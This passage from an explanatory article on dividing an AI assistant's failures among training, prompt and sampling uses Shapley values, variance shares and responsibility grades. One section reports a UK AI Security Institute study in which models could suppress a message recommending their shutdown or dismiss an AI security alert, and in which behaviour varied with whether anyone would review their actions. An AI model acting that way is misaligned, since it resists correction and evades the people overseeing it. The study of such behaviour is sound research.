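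Shapley effects average over the two orders and give the checkpoint 53% and the prompt 47%. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommend them for such cases, partly because they are never negative, whereas importance measures from some other extensions of the analysis of variance can be. However, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that they can't distinguish interaction from dependence between the inputs. The 53% from the logs therefore reflects both the interaction between the checkpoint and prompt and the company's habit of changing them together. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) gives an example in which correlation pushes a factor's Shapley effect above both of its Sobol indices, whereas with independent factors it always lies between them.

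### Strategic and non-strategic causes of unsanctioned behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute's study of unsanctioned behaviour is the largest attempt so far to divide the explanation of a language model's misbehaviour in this way. Järviniemi and colleagues collected its 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated working environments, some of them variations on the same scenario. In one environment, a model sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress a message that recommends shutting the model down. In another, a model working as a spam filter can dismiss a real security alert about an AI.

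They called six of their 12 factors strategic, because these affect whether the unsanctioned act would make sense as a means to a goal. The strategic factors are whether the model has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people want, whether the model is under threat, whether anyone will review its actions, whether the act would work, and whether the model's reasoning is said to be private. The non-strategic factors include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date.

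For each model they fitted their log-odds formula by logistic regression. The measure of fit was the log-likelihood, which is higher when the formula gives a higher probability to what the model actually did. They fitted the formula with only the strategic factors (log-likelihood A), only the non-strategic ones (B), all twelve (C) and none (D). The share of the strategic factors is

½ × [(A − D) + (C − B)] / (C − D)

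This is a Shapley value for two groups. It averages the improvement in fit from adding the strategic factors first and from adding them second, then divides by the improvement from all twelve factors. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 30 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and both together by 100. The strategic factors then add 30 when they come first and 50 (100 − 50) when they come second. The average is 40, so their share is 40%.

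Across models, the strategic factors contributed slightly more than half, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. The published chart covers 17 models, because the data on the other six were too limited. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend in the share as models became more capable. They say it is "somewhat unclear how to interpret these numbers".

One difficulty is the choice of conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues didn't sample the settings equally often, because they wanted to see more of the rare behaviour. The model had a stated goal in 89% of samples, and the unsanctioned act would have worked in 85%. In a formula without interactions, a factor with two settings contributes variance in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the frequency of one setting. At 89%, the goal instruction contributes only about 39% as much variance as it would at 50%. A more even mix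 could therefore have produced a noticeably different division between the two groups. The researchers accept that there is "no canonical choice of a sampling distribution", since even equal frequencies depend on which options somebody chose to include.

The strategic shares also depended on the choice of environments. Two environments with similar themes and structure gave extremely different shares. When the researchers left out four environments in which the behaviour was arguably innocent, the shares hardly changed for most models but changed a lot for some Claude models. The more capable half of the models moved substantially towards the non-strategic side. In one of the omitted environments, failing to send an email as instructed counted as misbehaviour, but many of these models had only asked the user to confirm first.

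The formula has no interaction terms. Järviniemi and colleagues ran one exploratory test of whether the prospect of success matters more when the model has a goal, when nobody is reviewing its actions or when it gets certain reasoning instructions, and found nothing significant. They didn't pursue this further, partly because they thought interactions were probably smaller than main effects. That may be true in their environments, but one exploratory test is weak evidence for it because interactions are harder to detect than main effects. Comparing the models also shows interactions between training and the contents of the prompt. Increasing the amount of irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's.

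They also checked how much of the predictable variation the regression captures. For a few pairs of model and environment, they ran some of the configurations 30 times each to estimate the failure rates directly, which showed how well any formula could predict the outcomes despite the random draw. Even with factors specific to each environment added, the regression captured only about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12-factor version often captured much less. A 50% strategic share is half of what the regression explains, so if the regression explains half of the predictable variation, the strategic factors account for about a quarter of it.

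The study doesn't apportion behaviour among training, prompt and sampling. All 12 factors are features of the text the model receives, the temperature was always 1, and each model has its own regression. An investigator could use the same method with "changes to the prompt" and "changes to the checkpoint" as the groups, but she would have to add interaction terms. The shares can also depend on the scale. In the refund table, the checkpoint's first-order share of the variance is 48% in percentage points but 75% on the log-odds scale these regressions use, because the step from 2% to 8% is much larger relative to the other steps on the log-odds scale.

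### Published shares for prompts and models

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 answers from each model to each version. They counted the ideas in each answer and used a program to score every idea's originality from 1 to 5.

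| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model and prompt jointly | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

With the same prompts and models, the prompt accounted for a large share of the variation in one outcome and almost none in another. Haase and colleagues point out that none of their prompts asked for a particular number of ideas. If half of the prompts had asked for five ideas and half for fifty, the prompt would surely have accounted for much more than 4% of the variation in the number of ideas.

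The prompt's 36% share also depends on which prompts the study used. Four of the ten were small changes to the basic version, such as a rewording or added spelling errors, and produced about the same scores as the original. Much of the prompt's share comes from a few prompts that pushed for unusual ideas, including one that began by calling the model the most creative person on the planet. With only the basic prompt and its small variations, the share would have been far lower. The models also differed more from each other under the creative-person prompt, where the variance between them was 0.112, compared with 0.037 under the basic one.

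The model's share includes more than training because Haase and colleagues left every model at its provider's default settings, so differences in default temperature count as differences between models. The 11% for repeated runs leaves out much of the random variation between single ideas, because an answer's originality is the average over all its ideas, sometimes more than 150 of them.

The reported 95% interval for the prompt's share of the variation in originality is 35.8% to 37.1%. It comes from resampling the answers within each pairing of model and prompt, so it measures how precisely the share is known for these ten prompts and 12 models. Gelman distinguishes the variation among the groups in a study from the variation in the larger population they might represent. The best estimates of the two are about the same, but the second is much less certain. Ten prompts are too few to determine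 the share for prompts in general to within a percentage point.

A single bad prompt can account for most of the variance in a decomposition. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using several wordings of the prompt. With four wordings, prompts and their interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. If Messing had kept that wording and marked the cut-off responses as wrong, the prompt's share would have been 70%.

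Messing excluded it because the study was meant to measure sensitivity to equivalent wordings, and a prompt with a different answer format isn't equivalent. But in a failure investigation, the faulty wording might be the prompt the company deployed. The 2.7% would then not excuse the prompt's author, since it applies only to well-made prompts.

### Deciding where to sample more

Variance shares are most useful for planning further measurements. Messing's framework estimates the components from a small pilot study and predicts how precise a larger one would be. Leaving out the interactions, the variance of an average score is

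(variance between items) / N + (variance between prompts) / V + (variance between judges) / M + (variance between repeats) / (N × V × M × R)

for N test items, V wordings of the prompt, M judges and R repeats of each combination. Each source shrinks only when the researcher takes more of it.

Suppose the refund investigator wants the average failure rate over all the retailer's complaints under the new settings. The true average is 62%, and the rates for individual complaints have a standard deviation of 20 points. Differences between complaints then make up 17% of the variance of single runs and the random draw makes up 83%. She can afford 1,000 runs:

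| Complaints | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |

The random draw accounts for by far the larger share of the variance but adds almost nothing to the error, because she averages over 1,000 draws and only ten complaints. To decide what to sample, she has to divide each variance component by the number of times her design averages over it.

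Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety test from the industry body MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three language models judged 141 responses. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 17%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but judges' different reactions to the wording accounted for 12%. Messing projected that moving from one judge and one wording to three of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

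The best use of extra runs also depends on whether the aim is to score one model or compare two. In Messing's MMLU analysis, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most and repeating them helped little. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and typically found more variation from repeated answers than from the choice of questions. The results are compatible because a hard question lowers both models' scores and so has little effect on the difference between them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% would normally have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

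An investigator comparing the old prompt with the new one should therefore run the same complaints under both. The high failure rates of complaints that fail often under either prompt then cancel out of the difference, and repeated runs become more worthwhile. The investigator still needs more complaints if the prompt's effect varies across complaints.

### Checking how stable a finding is

An estimate of the variance between prompts or judges also shows whether a conclusion would hold with different ones. Messing simulated studies that used one judge and one wording to decide which of two chatbots gave the better answer. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often. With 2,000 comparisons, it did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval but left it centred on the result for one judge and one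 wording.

The public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has published intervals that include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. These intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A claim that a new checkpoint is worse than the old one may likewise hold only for the harness used in the test.

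Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether the noise from sampling and prompt wording was larger than the differences between models. They put ten questions from international surveys of values to 12 models. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over repeated runs to the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the system prompt, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1, meaning the noise was larger, for 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question. For GPT-4o, it exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions.

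Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if the sources are independent, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, so some of the 49 pairs would pass a less strict test. The ratio also depends on which models are compared. Adding a model with very different answers would have increased the spread between models and lowered the ratios without making any other model more consistent.

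## Dividing the rise in the failure rate

The retailer's management wants to know how much of the 60-point rise in the failure rate, from 2% to 62%, to attribute to each of the new checkpoint (T), the new prompt (P) and the higher temperature (S). The effects of changing one factor at a time don't answer this, because they don't add up to 60 points. Restoring the old versions one at a time gives drops that total 210% of the rise, while adding the new ones one at a time to the old system gives increases that total only 10%.

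### Fractions that add up to more than the whole

Epidemiologists have the same problem. An exposure's attributable fraction is the share of cases of a disease that would not occur if nobody had that exposure. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites figures for deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide, with 39.1% attributed to smoking and 31.8% to alcohol. With a diet low in fruit, high body mass index and chewing tobacco, the five fractions add up to 115.8%. The total can exceed 100% because a death counts towards both the smoking and alcohol fractions if giving up either habit would have prevented the cancer.

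A faulty calculation can also inflate the sum. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that nobody has together. Their fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, or 54.2% in total, although removing both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cases. The error arises because the formula for each fraction excludes cases due to the other exposure from the total. As shares of all cases, the fractions would be 11% and 33%, which add up to the correct figure. The refund investigator doesn't have this problem, because she measures every effect in points of the same failure rate.

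One remedy is to remove the exposures in sequence and credit each with the further drop it brings. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes how Eide and Gefeller did this for chronic cough. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%, so dust got the remaining 10.0%. The shares add up to the combined total, but *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* points out that an exposure's share can depend on which others the researcher removes first.

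The refund investigator can introduce her three changes in six orders:

| Order | Points to T | Points to P | Points to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, P, S | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| T, S, P | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| P, T, S | 42 | 0 | 18 |
| P, S, T | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| S, T, P | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| S, P, T | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 31 | 22 | 7 |

Every row adds up to 60, but the checkpoint gets 6 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes last. Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging over all orders, which gives the last row.

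### The Shapley value

This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a group of players gain by cooperating. Here the players are the three changes. For any set A of changes, let v(A) be the rise in the failure rate when only those changes are in place. The share of change i is then the sum, over every set A that doesn't contain i, of

[a! × (n − a − 1)! / n!] × [v(A with i) − v(A)]

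where n is the number of changes and a is the number of changes in A. The second bracket is the number of points that i adds once the changes in A are in place. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly those changes come before i. For the checkpoint, the formula gives

1/3 × 6 + 1/6 × 42 + 1/6 × 12 + 1/3 × 60 = 31

The checkpoint accounts for 31 points (52%) of the rise, the prompt for 22 (37%) and the temperature for 7 (12%). With 1,000 runs per combination, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points for the checkpoint and 1.6 for the temperature, counting only random variation between runs.

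Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies. In terms of the refund case they are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole rise.
- Symmetry: two changes that add the same number of points to every combination of the others get equal shares.
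- Dummy: a change that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the investigator divides two kinds of failure separately, each change's two shares add up to its share of the total.

Giving each of the three changes 20 points would satisfy every axiom except additivity. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent" as the symmetry and dummy axioms. They add that the sum of two games doesn't mean much.

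The sum of failure rates, however, does have a meaning. Suppose a run can pay at most one unauthorised refund, either above or below $50. The rates for large and small refunds then add up to the overall rate, and an investigator would want the amounts she attributes to each cause to add up in the same way. This additivity requirement rules out an equal split. If the temperature affected only small refunds, an equal split would give it a third of the rise in small refunds and none of the rise in large ones, but a third of the total rise.

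### Who gets the joint points

The investigator can also calculate the Shapley value by first separating the parts of the rise that require more than one change. The new checkpoint and new prompt together add 42 points. The checkpoint alone adds 6 and the prompt alone adds none, so the other 36 require both changes. She finds the other joint parts in the same way, subtracting the parts due to any smaller set of the same changes. Game theorists call these parts Harsanyi dividends.

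| Part of the rise | Points | Share of T | Share of P | Share of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T alone | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Only T and P together | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Only T and S together | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only all three together | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 31 | 22 | 7 |

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) explains that the Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the players needed for it. Only 6 of the checkpoint's 31 points come from its effect alone. The other 25, and all the points assigned to the prompt and the temperature, are equal shares of joint effects.

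Within the 36-point part, the checkpoint and the prompt are interchangeable because neither adds anything without the other, so the symmetry axiom gives them equal shares. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that other common axioms do not require equal shares. In its example, three factors are multiplied together, so the outcome is 1 only if all three are present. The Shapley value gives each factor a third. A rule that introduces the factors in one fixed order gives everything to the last, yet satisfies every axiom the paper considers except symmetry.

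Lewontin's example of the bricklayer and the mortar mixer shows what the symmetry axiom adds. Neither man can build the wall without the other, so the Shapley value credits each with half of it, however long each one worked. This doesn't answer Lewontin's objection, because the equal shares come from the axiom, not from measuring what each man did.

The equal split is a reasonable convention when two parties have to share a bill and nothing else distinguishes them. But the parties often differ in ways that a response table doesn't show, and these differences could justify an unequal split. For example, the vendor may have warned its customers that the new checkpoint follows instructions more literally, or the retailer may have skipped its usual tests.

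One advantage of the Shapley value in a dispute is that it gives the same shares whether the parties start from the old system or the new one. If the investigator restores the old versions in every possible order and averages the drops, she gets 31, 22 and 7 points again. But the joint parts depend on the direction. Starting from the new system, restoring the prompt alone removes 48 points, restoring the checkpoint alone removes 60, and restoring both also removes 60, so the joint part is an overlap of 48 points.

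### How the shares change when the table does not

The investigator makes several choices before applying the formula. Every row of the table below uses the same failure rates, but two rows also require an assumption about the separate edits within the new prompt.

| Choice | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three changes, in percentage points | 52% | 37% | 12% |
| Three changes, in log-odds | 66% | 26% | 8% |
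| P and S counted as one change, "deployment" | 55% | 45% for both | |
| P counted as two edits, both needed for its effect | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| P counted as two edits, either one sufficient | 63% | 23% | 13% |
| Temperature left off the list | 60% | 40% | – |

The checkpoint's step from 2% to 8% makes up a third of the whole rise on the log-odds scale, compared with a tenth in percentage points. One argument for using percentage points here is that the rates of large and small refunds add up to the overall rate, but their log-odds do not.

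Merging the prompt and the temperature into one player helps the retailer slightly. The 54 joint points then split in half, so the checkpoint gets 6 + 27 = 33 points. Counting the prompt as several edits can have a larger effect, even though the deployed assistant stays the same. If the prompt works only when two edits are both present, each edit counts as a full player alongside the checkpoint, and the checkpoint's share drops to 40%. If either edit is enough, each makes the other redundant, and the checkpoint's share rises to 63%.

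Kumar and colleagues describe the same difficulty with redundant inputs to a model. They imagine two auditors checking the same system for fairness, where one feature perfectly tracks another, more sensitive one. The auditor who counts both features gets different values from the one who counts only the sensitive feature. The investigator should therefore choose the players before she knows how the shares come out. If the question is how to divide a cost between a vendor and a retailer, there is a good case for one player per organisation.

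In the last row, the investigator hasn't noticed that the temperature changed and tests everything at the higher setting. The failure rate still rises from 2% to 62%, and the shares still add up to 60 points. The temperature's 7 points go to the other two changes, 5 to the checkpoint and 2 to the prompt. Shares that add up to the total rise are therefore not evidence that the list of causes is complete.

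### Criticism from research on explaining models

Most published criticism of Shapley values concerns a different use, explaining a model's prediction by dividing it among input features such as a loan applicant's age and income. A model usually can't run without one of its inputs, so the analyst has to decide how to handle a missing feature. Kumar and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The analyst can average over the values that are plausible given the other features, which requires another model of how the features are related. Or she can draw values without regard to the other features, which may produce impossible cases that were absent from the model's training data.

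The refund investigator avoids most of this problem because a "missing" change means the old version is in place. She may still have to test combinations that nobody would deploy, such as a new prompt that refers to a tool the old checkpoint never learned to use.

Kumar and colleagues also object that the Shapley value reveals little about models in which effects multiply. If a prediction is the product of several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same share, even when one value is much larger than another. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* shows how even the shares can be when effects multiply. It models 11 barriers that a person must get past to have an algorithm's decision corrected. The largest share is 11.0% and the fifth largest 9.7%, compared with 9.1% each in an equal split. The paper calls these figures a "model-attributed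 allocation", not a causal claim, and the same description would suit the refund shares.

A more practical objection is that the shares don't correspond to the effect of any particular repair, which is only one of the differences that the Shapley value averages. The new prompt adds 0, 36 or 48 points depending on the other settings, and never 22. A manager who reads "22 points are due to the prompt" might expect restoring the old one to remove 22 points, when it would remove 48. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists using a popular Shapley tool misunderstood its values but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

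Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for some classifiers, features irrelevant to a prediction get higher Shapley values than relevant ones. A variation on the refund case shows how a change that matters can get a Shapley value of 0. Suppose the old system fails 40% of the time. The new prompt alone lowers this to 10%, the new checkpoint alone leaves it at 40%, and the two together raise it to 70%. The prompt removes 30 points with the old checkpoint and adds 30 with the new one, so its Shapley value is 0, and the checkpoint gets the whole rise. Yet restoring the old prompt in the deployed system would lower the failure rate from 70% to 40%.

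Defenders can reply that Shapley values and the critics' idea of relevance are different measures that don't have to match. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that advocates promised more, and quotes an early paper as saying that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a contribution of 0. The dummy axiom does guarantee a zero for a change that has no effect in any combination. It doesn't guarantee that a change with a zero has no effect, or that a change with a large share matters in the combination somebody deployed, so the critics are right about people who read the values as if it did. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes later work that tries to repair or replace the values by building scores from sets of features that are enough to determine a prediction.

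Verdinelli and Wasserman reject some of the axioms. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), which reviews their 2024 critique, requiring the shares to add up to a total may distort them when variables are correlated or interact. That is a good reason not to use Shapley values to find the most important change, but a retailer dividing a bill still needs shares that add up to the total.

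### Alternatives to the equal split

Asymmetric Shapley values average over only some of the orders. Kumar and colleagues report that Frye and others proposed using the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the investigator always introduces the checkpoint first, it gets 6 points, the prompt 42 and the temperature 12. She could defend that choice if the retailer had rewritten the prompt because of the new checkpoint, but it cuts the checkpoint's share from 52% to 10%.

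Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) also cites Kelen and colleagues, who found that asymmetric values give counter-intuitive results outside a restricted class of models.

Weighted Shapley values split each joint part in proportion to weights chosen in advance. If a contract made the vendor twice as responsible as whoever set each of the other factors, the checkpoint would get 40 points, the prompt 15 and the temperature 5. Guillermo Owen's method, which suits players who belong to groups, averages over only the orders that keep each group together. Grouping the prompt and the temperature under the retailer gives the checkpoint 33 points, the prompt 21 and the temperature 6. This keeps the two-way split between vendor and retailer while dividing the retailer's part between its two factors.

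An interaction index measures how much the effect of one change depends on another. The joint effect of the new checkpoint and the new prompt is 36 points at the old temperature and 48 at the higher one, so an index that averages over the temperature gives 42. Someone deciding which combinations to test before the next release may find this index more useful than a share. The indices for the three pairs are 42, 12 and 6, which happen to add up to 60, although they aren't designed to.

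The investigator can also leave the joint parts unsplit. *Attributing effects to interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) shows how to divide the effect of one exposure into a part due to its interaction with a second exposure and a part that remains when the second is absent. The two exposures must be independent. Suppose the retailer keeps the old temperature and uses the new prompt for a random half of its customers. The new checkpoint then raises the failure rate by 24 points on average, of which 18 are due to its interaction with the new prompt and 6 would remain under the old prompt. If the retailer has to keep the new checkpoint, going back to the old prompt for all customers would remove three quarters of the checkpoint's effect.

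Lee and Wu report joint parts for whole populations. They attribute deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan as follows:

| Attributed to | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Smoking without betel chewing as a partner cause | 19.7% |
| Betel chewing without smoking as a partner cause | 18.5% |
| Smoking and betel chewing acting together | 27.1% |
| Neither | 34.7% |

The shares add up to 100%, and a reader can still use them to calculate the effect of an intervention. Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, the sum of the 18.5% and the 27.1%. Lee and Wu's method requires assumptions that they admit are hard to check, including that neither habit ever prevents the disease. Lee and Wu leave open how to divide the 27.1% between smoking and betel chewing.

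The equivalent report for the refund case would attribute 10% of the rise to the checkpoint alone, 60% only to the checkpoint and prompt together, 10% only to the checkpoint and temperature together, and 20% only to all three. These figures still depend on the scale and on starting from the old system, but they don't rely on an equal split. Epidemiology's reporting guidelines, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, describe a layout that gives the separate and joint effects so that readers can assess the interaction on whichever scale they prefer. An investigator with eight failure rates can print all eight. If the parties need a single figure each, she can also give the Shapley values and state that she used that rule.

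### Dividing an agent's failure among its steps

Researchers have started using Shapley values to find which part of an AI agent's work caused a failure. In Shah's Causal Agent Replay, the players are the steps of one failed run. To evaluate a set of steps, the program keeps those steps unchanged, reruns the others with the model, and counts how often the run still fails. The number of possible orders of the steps grows too quickly to try them all, so the program samples orders at random, pairing each with its reverse.

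Shah tested this on an artificial process with a known answer, in which a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the program redraws it, so a fresh run fails 9% of the time. The rise to be divided is therefore 91 points, from 9% to the failed run's 100%, and by symmetry each of the two steps should get 45.5. The program gave them 44 and 45 points and a third, irrelevant step almost none, for a total of 90.9. Shah validated the method only on such planted failures. The result shows that the program calculates Shapley values correctly, but it doesn't show that they are the right measure of blame for a real agent.

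Shah's program resamples the steps but keeps the checkpoint, prompt and temperature the same. The shares therefore measure how much the failure depended on the model's sampled choices. An investigator who wants to divide the failure between training and prompt has to change the checkpoint and the prompt instead. Shah's tool can swap the model or edit the text it receives, but the Shapley calculation doesn't use these options.

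Sharma studied simulated payment systems in which an agent can lose money either through its own decisions or because messages between computers arrive late or not at all. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so a replay with one message repaired differs from the original only in that repair. In one episode, a dropped message and a reordered one together cost $28. Repairing either would have saved the full $28, and the Shapley value assigns $14 to each.

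Sharma planted the causes of 545 losses and checked whether several methods could find them. Repairing one message at a time identified the cause in every case except the 70 where either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, because repairing one fault left the other in place. Shapley values identified the cause in all 545 cases but took an average of 280.1 replays per episode. A search for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removes the loss also identified every cause, and it averaged 2.3 replays. An engineer who only wants to know what to fix therefore doesn't need to compute a full division.

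In a separate set of simulated episodes without planted causes, the effects of single repairs did not add up to the total in 27.8% of the episodes in which faults cost money. Sharma warns that this rate comes from the simulator and should not be expected in practice. Some values were negative because a missing message occasionally kept an agent from making a bad decision, so Sharma calls the values "signed allocations" instead of shares.

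The study also shows how much an incomplete list of causes can matter. A method that could vary only the agent's actions blamed the agent for all $114,383.40 of the planted losses due to faulty messages, because it could not assign blame to any cause outside the agent.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested automatic methods on 184 failures that nobody had planted, all from systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which was the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods, which had a language model read the log, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

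Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, combined Shapley values with a method for inferring causes from logs. On the same data, they found the right step in 36.2% of failures in automatically generated systems and 18.2% in a hand-built one, compared with 25.5% and 7.0% for the best language-model readers. In the generated systems, they named the responsible agent less often than one of those readers did (48.5% against 54.3%). When they removed the Shapley component, accuracy in the generated systems fell to 42.1% for agents and 24.5% for steps. These differences are uncertain because they tested on only a tenth of the 184 failures, or about 18.

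Ma and colleagues also had a language model use their diagnoses to repair 50 failed runs. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, while random repairs raised it only to 18.3%. This is good evidence that the diagnoses were useful, but not that the Shapley values measured each agent's share. That's because Ma and colleagues multiply each agent's Shapley value by an estimate of how much the outcome would improve if the agent had performed normally, and use the product to choose one culprit. The labels can't be used to check the shares either, since each names a single agent and a single step.

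Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose Shapley values only for successful runs. They score a failed run as zero, which leaves no credit to divide, so for failures they look for the first error instead. They report no experiments.

Jiang and colleagues question whether removing an agent can define its contribution at all. Agents in a team respond to one another's messages, so when one is removed, the others receive different text and act differently. The change in the score therefore partly measures how they adapted. The effect also depends on the order in which the agents work. And if two agents supply the same crucial fact, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both appear to contribute nothing. This last objection applies to removing agents one at a time but not to the Shapley value, which would split the credit between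 the two.

Their alternative has a language model trace which statements in a single run led to later ones, then divides the credit among the agents along those chains. For 50 medical questions, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with ordinary Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time. But they had designed that task so that the agents worked independently, which is where the objection to removal matters least. In four more complex workflows, they planted errors in each agent's output, and their scores mostly predicted which agents' errors did the most damage. Some agents contributed little to the content but could still ruin the result, so an agent that gets little credit for a success may still play a large part in a failure.

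The objection is weaker for the refund assistant, because the investigator replaces each checkpoint or prompt with the old version the retailer used, rather than removing it. Replacing the prompt changes everything the assistant writes afterwards, but that is part of the effect she wants to measure.

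## Grading each factor's responsibility for one failed run

An investigator with the log of a single unauthorised refund wants to know how much the new checkpoint (T), the new prompt (P) and the higher temperature (S) each mattered to it. She has no 60-point rise to divide among them, and Lewontin's objection rules out dividing a single event into shares. But she can still grade each factor by how close it came to determining the outcome.

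The simplest test is whether the refund would have gone out without the factor. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and it fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. Each of the three wounds would have killed him on its own, so he would still have died if one of the shots had not been fired. By the but-for test, none of the shots caused his death.

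*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) starts from a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl that avoids this result. The definition uses structural equations, which calculate each variable's value from the others and describe what would happen if somebody changed one. In the siege, the equation says that the barrister dies if at least one marksman shoots. A shot counts as a cause if the death would depend on it after some change to the other variables. If the other two marksmen had held their fire, the first one's shot would have decided whether the barrister lived, so it was a cause. The full definition also restricts which changes are allowed, so that they can't create a dependence unrelated to how the outcome came about.

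Chockler and Halpern then turn the number of changes into a grade. A factor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor alone decides the outcome. Something that isn't a cause gets 0. Each marksman gets 1/3, because the other two would have to hold their fire. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter gets 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive and each of those six voters gets 1.

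### Grades for a refund

Suppose the investigator knows that a run fails if the new checkpoint is in place together with the new prompt, the higher temperature or both:

refund = T and (P or S)

All three changes were in place when the refund went out. Restoring the old checkpoint would have stopped it, so the checkpoint's degree of responsibility is 1. Restoring the old prompt would not have been enough, because the higher temperature would still have led to the refund. The prompt becomes decisive only after one other change, restoring the old temperature, so it gets 1/2. The temperature gets 1/2 for the same reason.

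The three grades add up to 2. The Shapley values for the same run add up to 1, as they do for the other two kinds of run in this table:

| The run fails with | Responsibility of T, P, S | Shapley values of T, P, S |
|---|---|---|
| T and either P or S | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| All three changes | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one of the three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

If the run needed all three changes to produce the refund, restoring any one old version would have prevented it. If any one change was enough to cause the refund, preventing it would have required restoring all three. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but the degrees of responsibility are three times as high in the first. An engineer looking for a repair therefore learns more from the degrees of responsibility than from the Shapley values, but a retailer and a vendor can't use the degrees directly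 to split a bill.

Chockler and Halpern discuss who should pay for damage that has more than one cause. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but it doesn't follow that each owes $50. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. If breaking the bottle had taken both rocks, each thrower would have a degree of responsibility of 1, but that wouldn't entitle the owner to $200.

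### Averaging over the random draw

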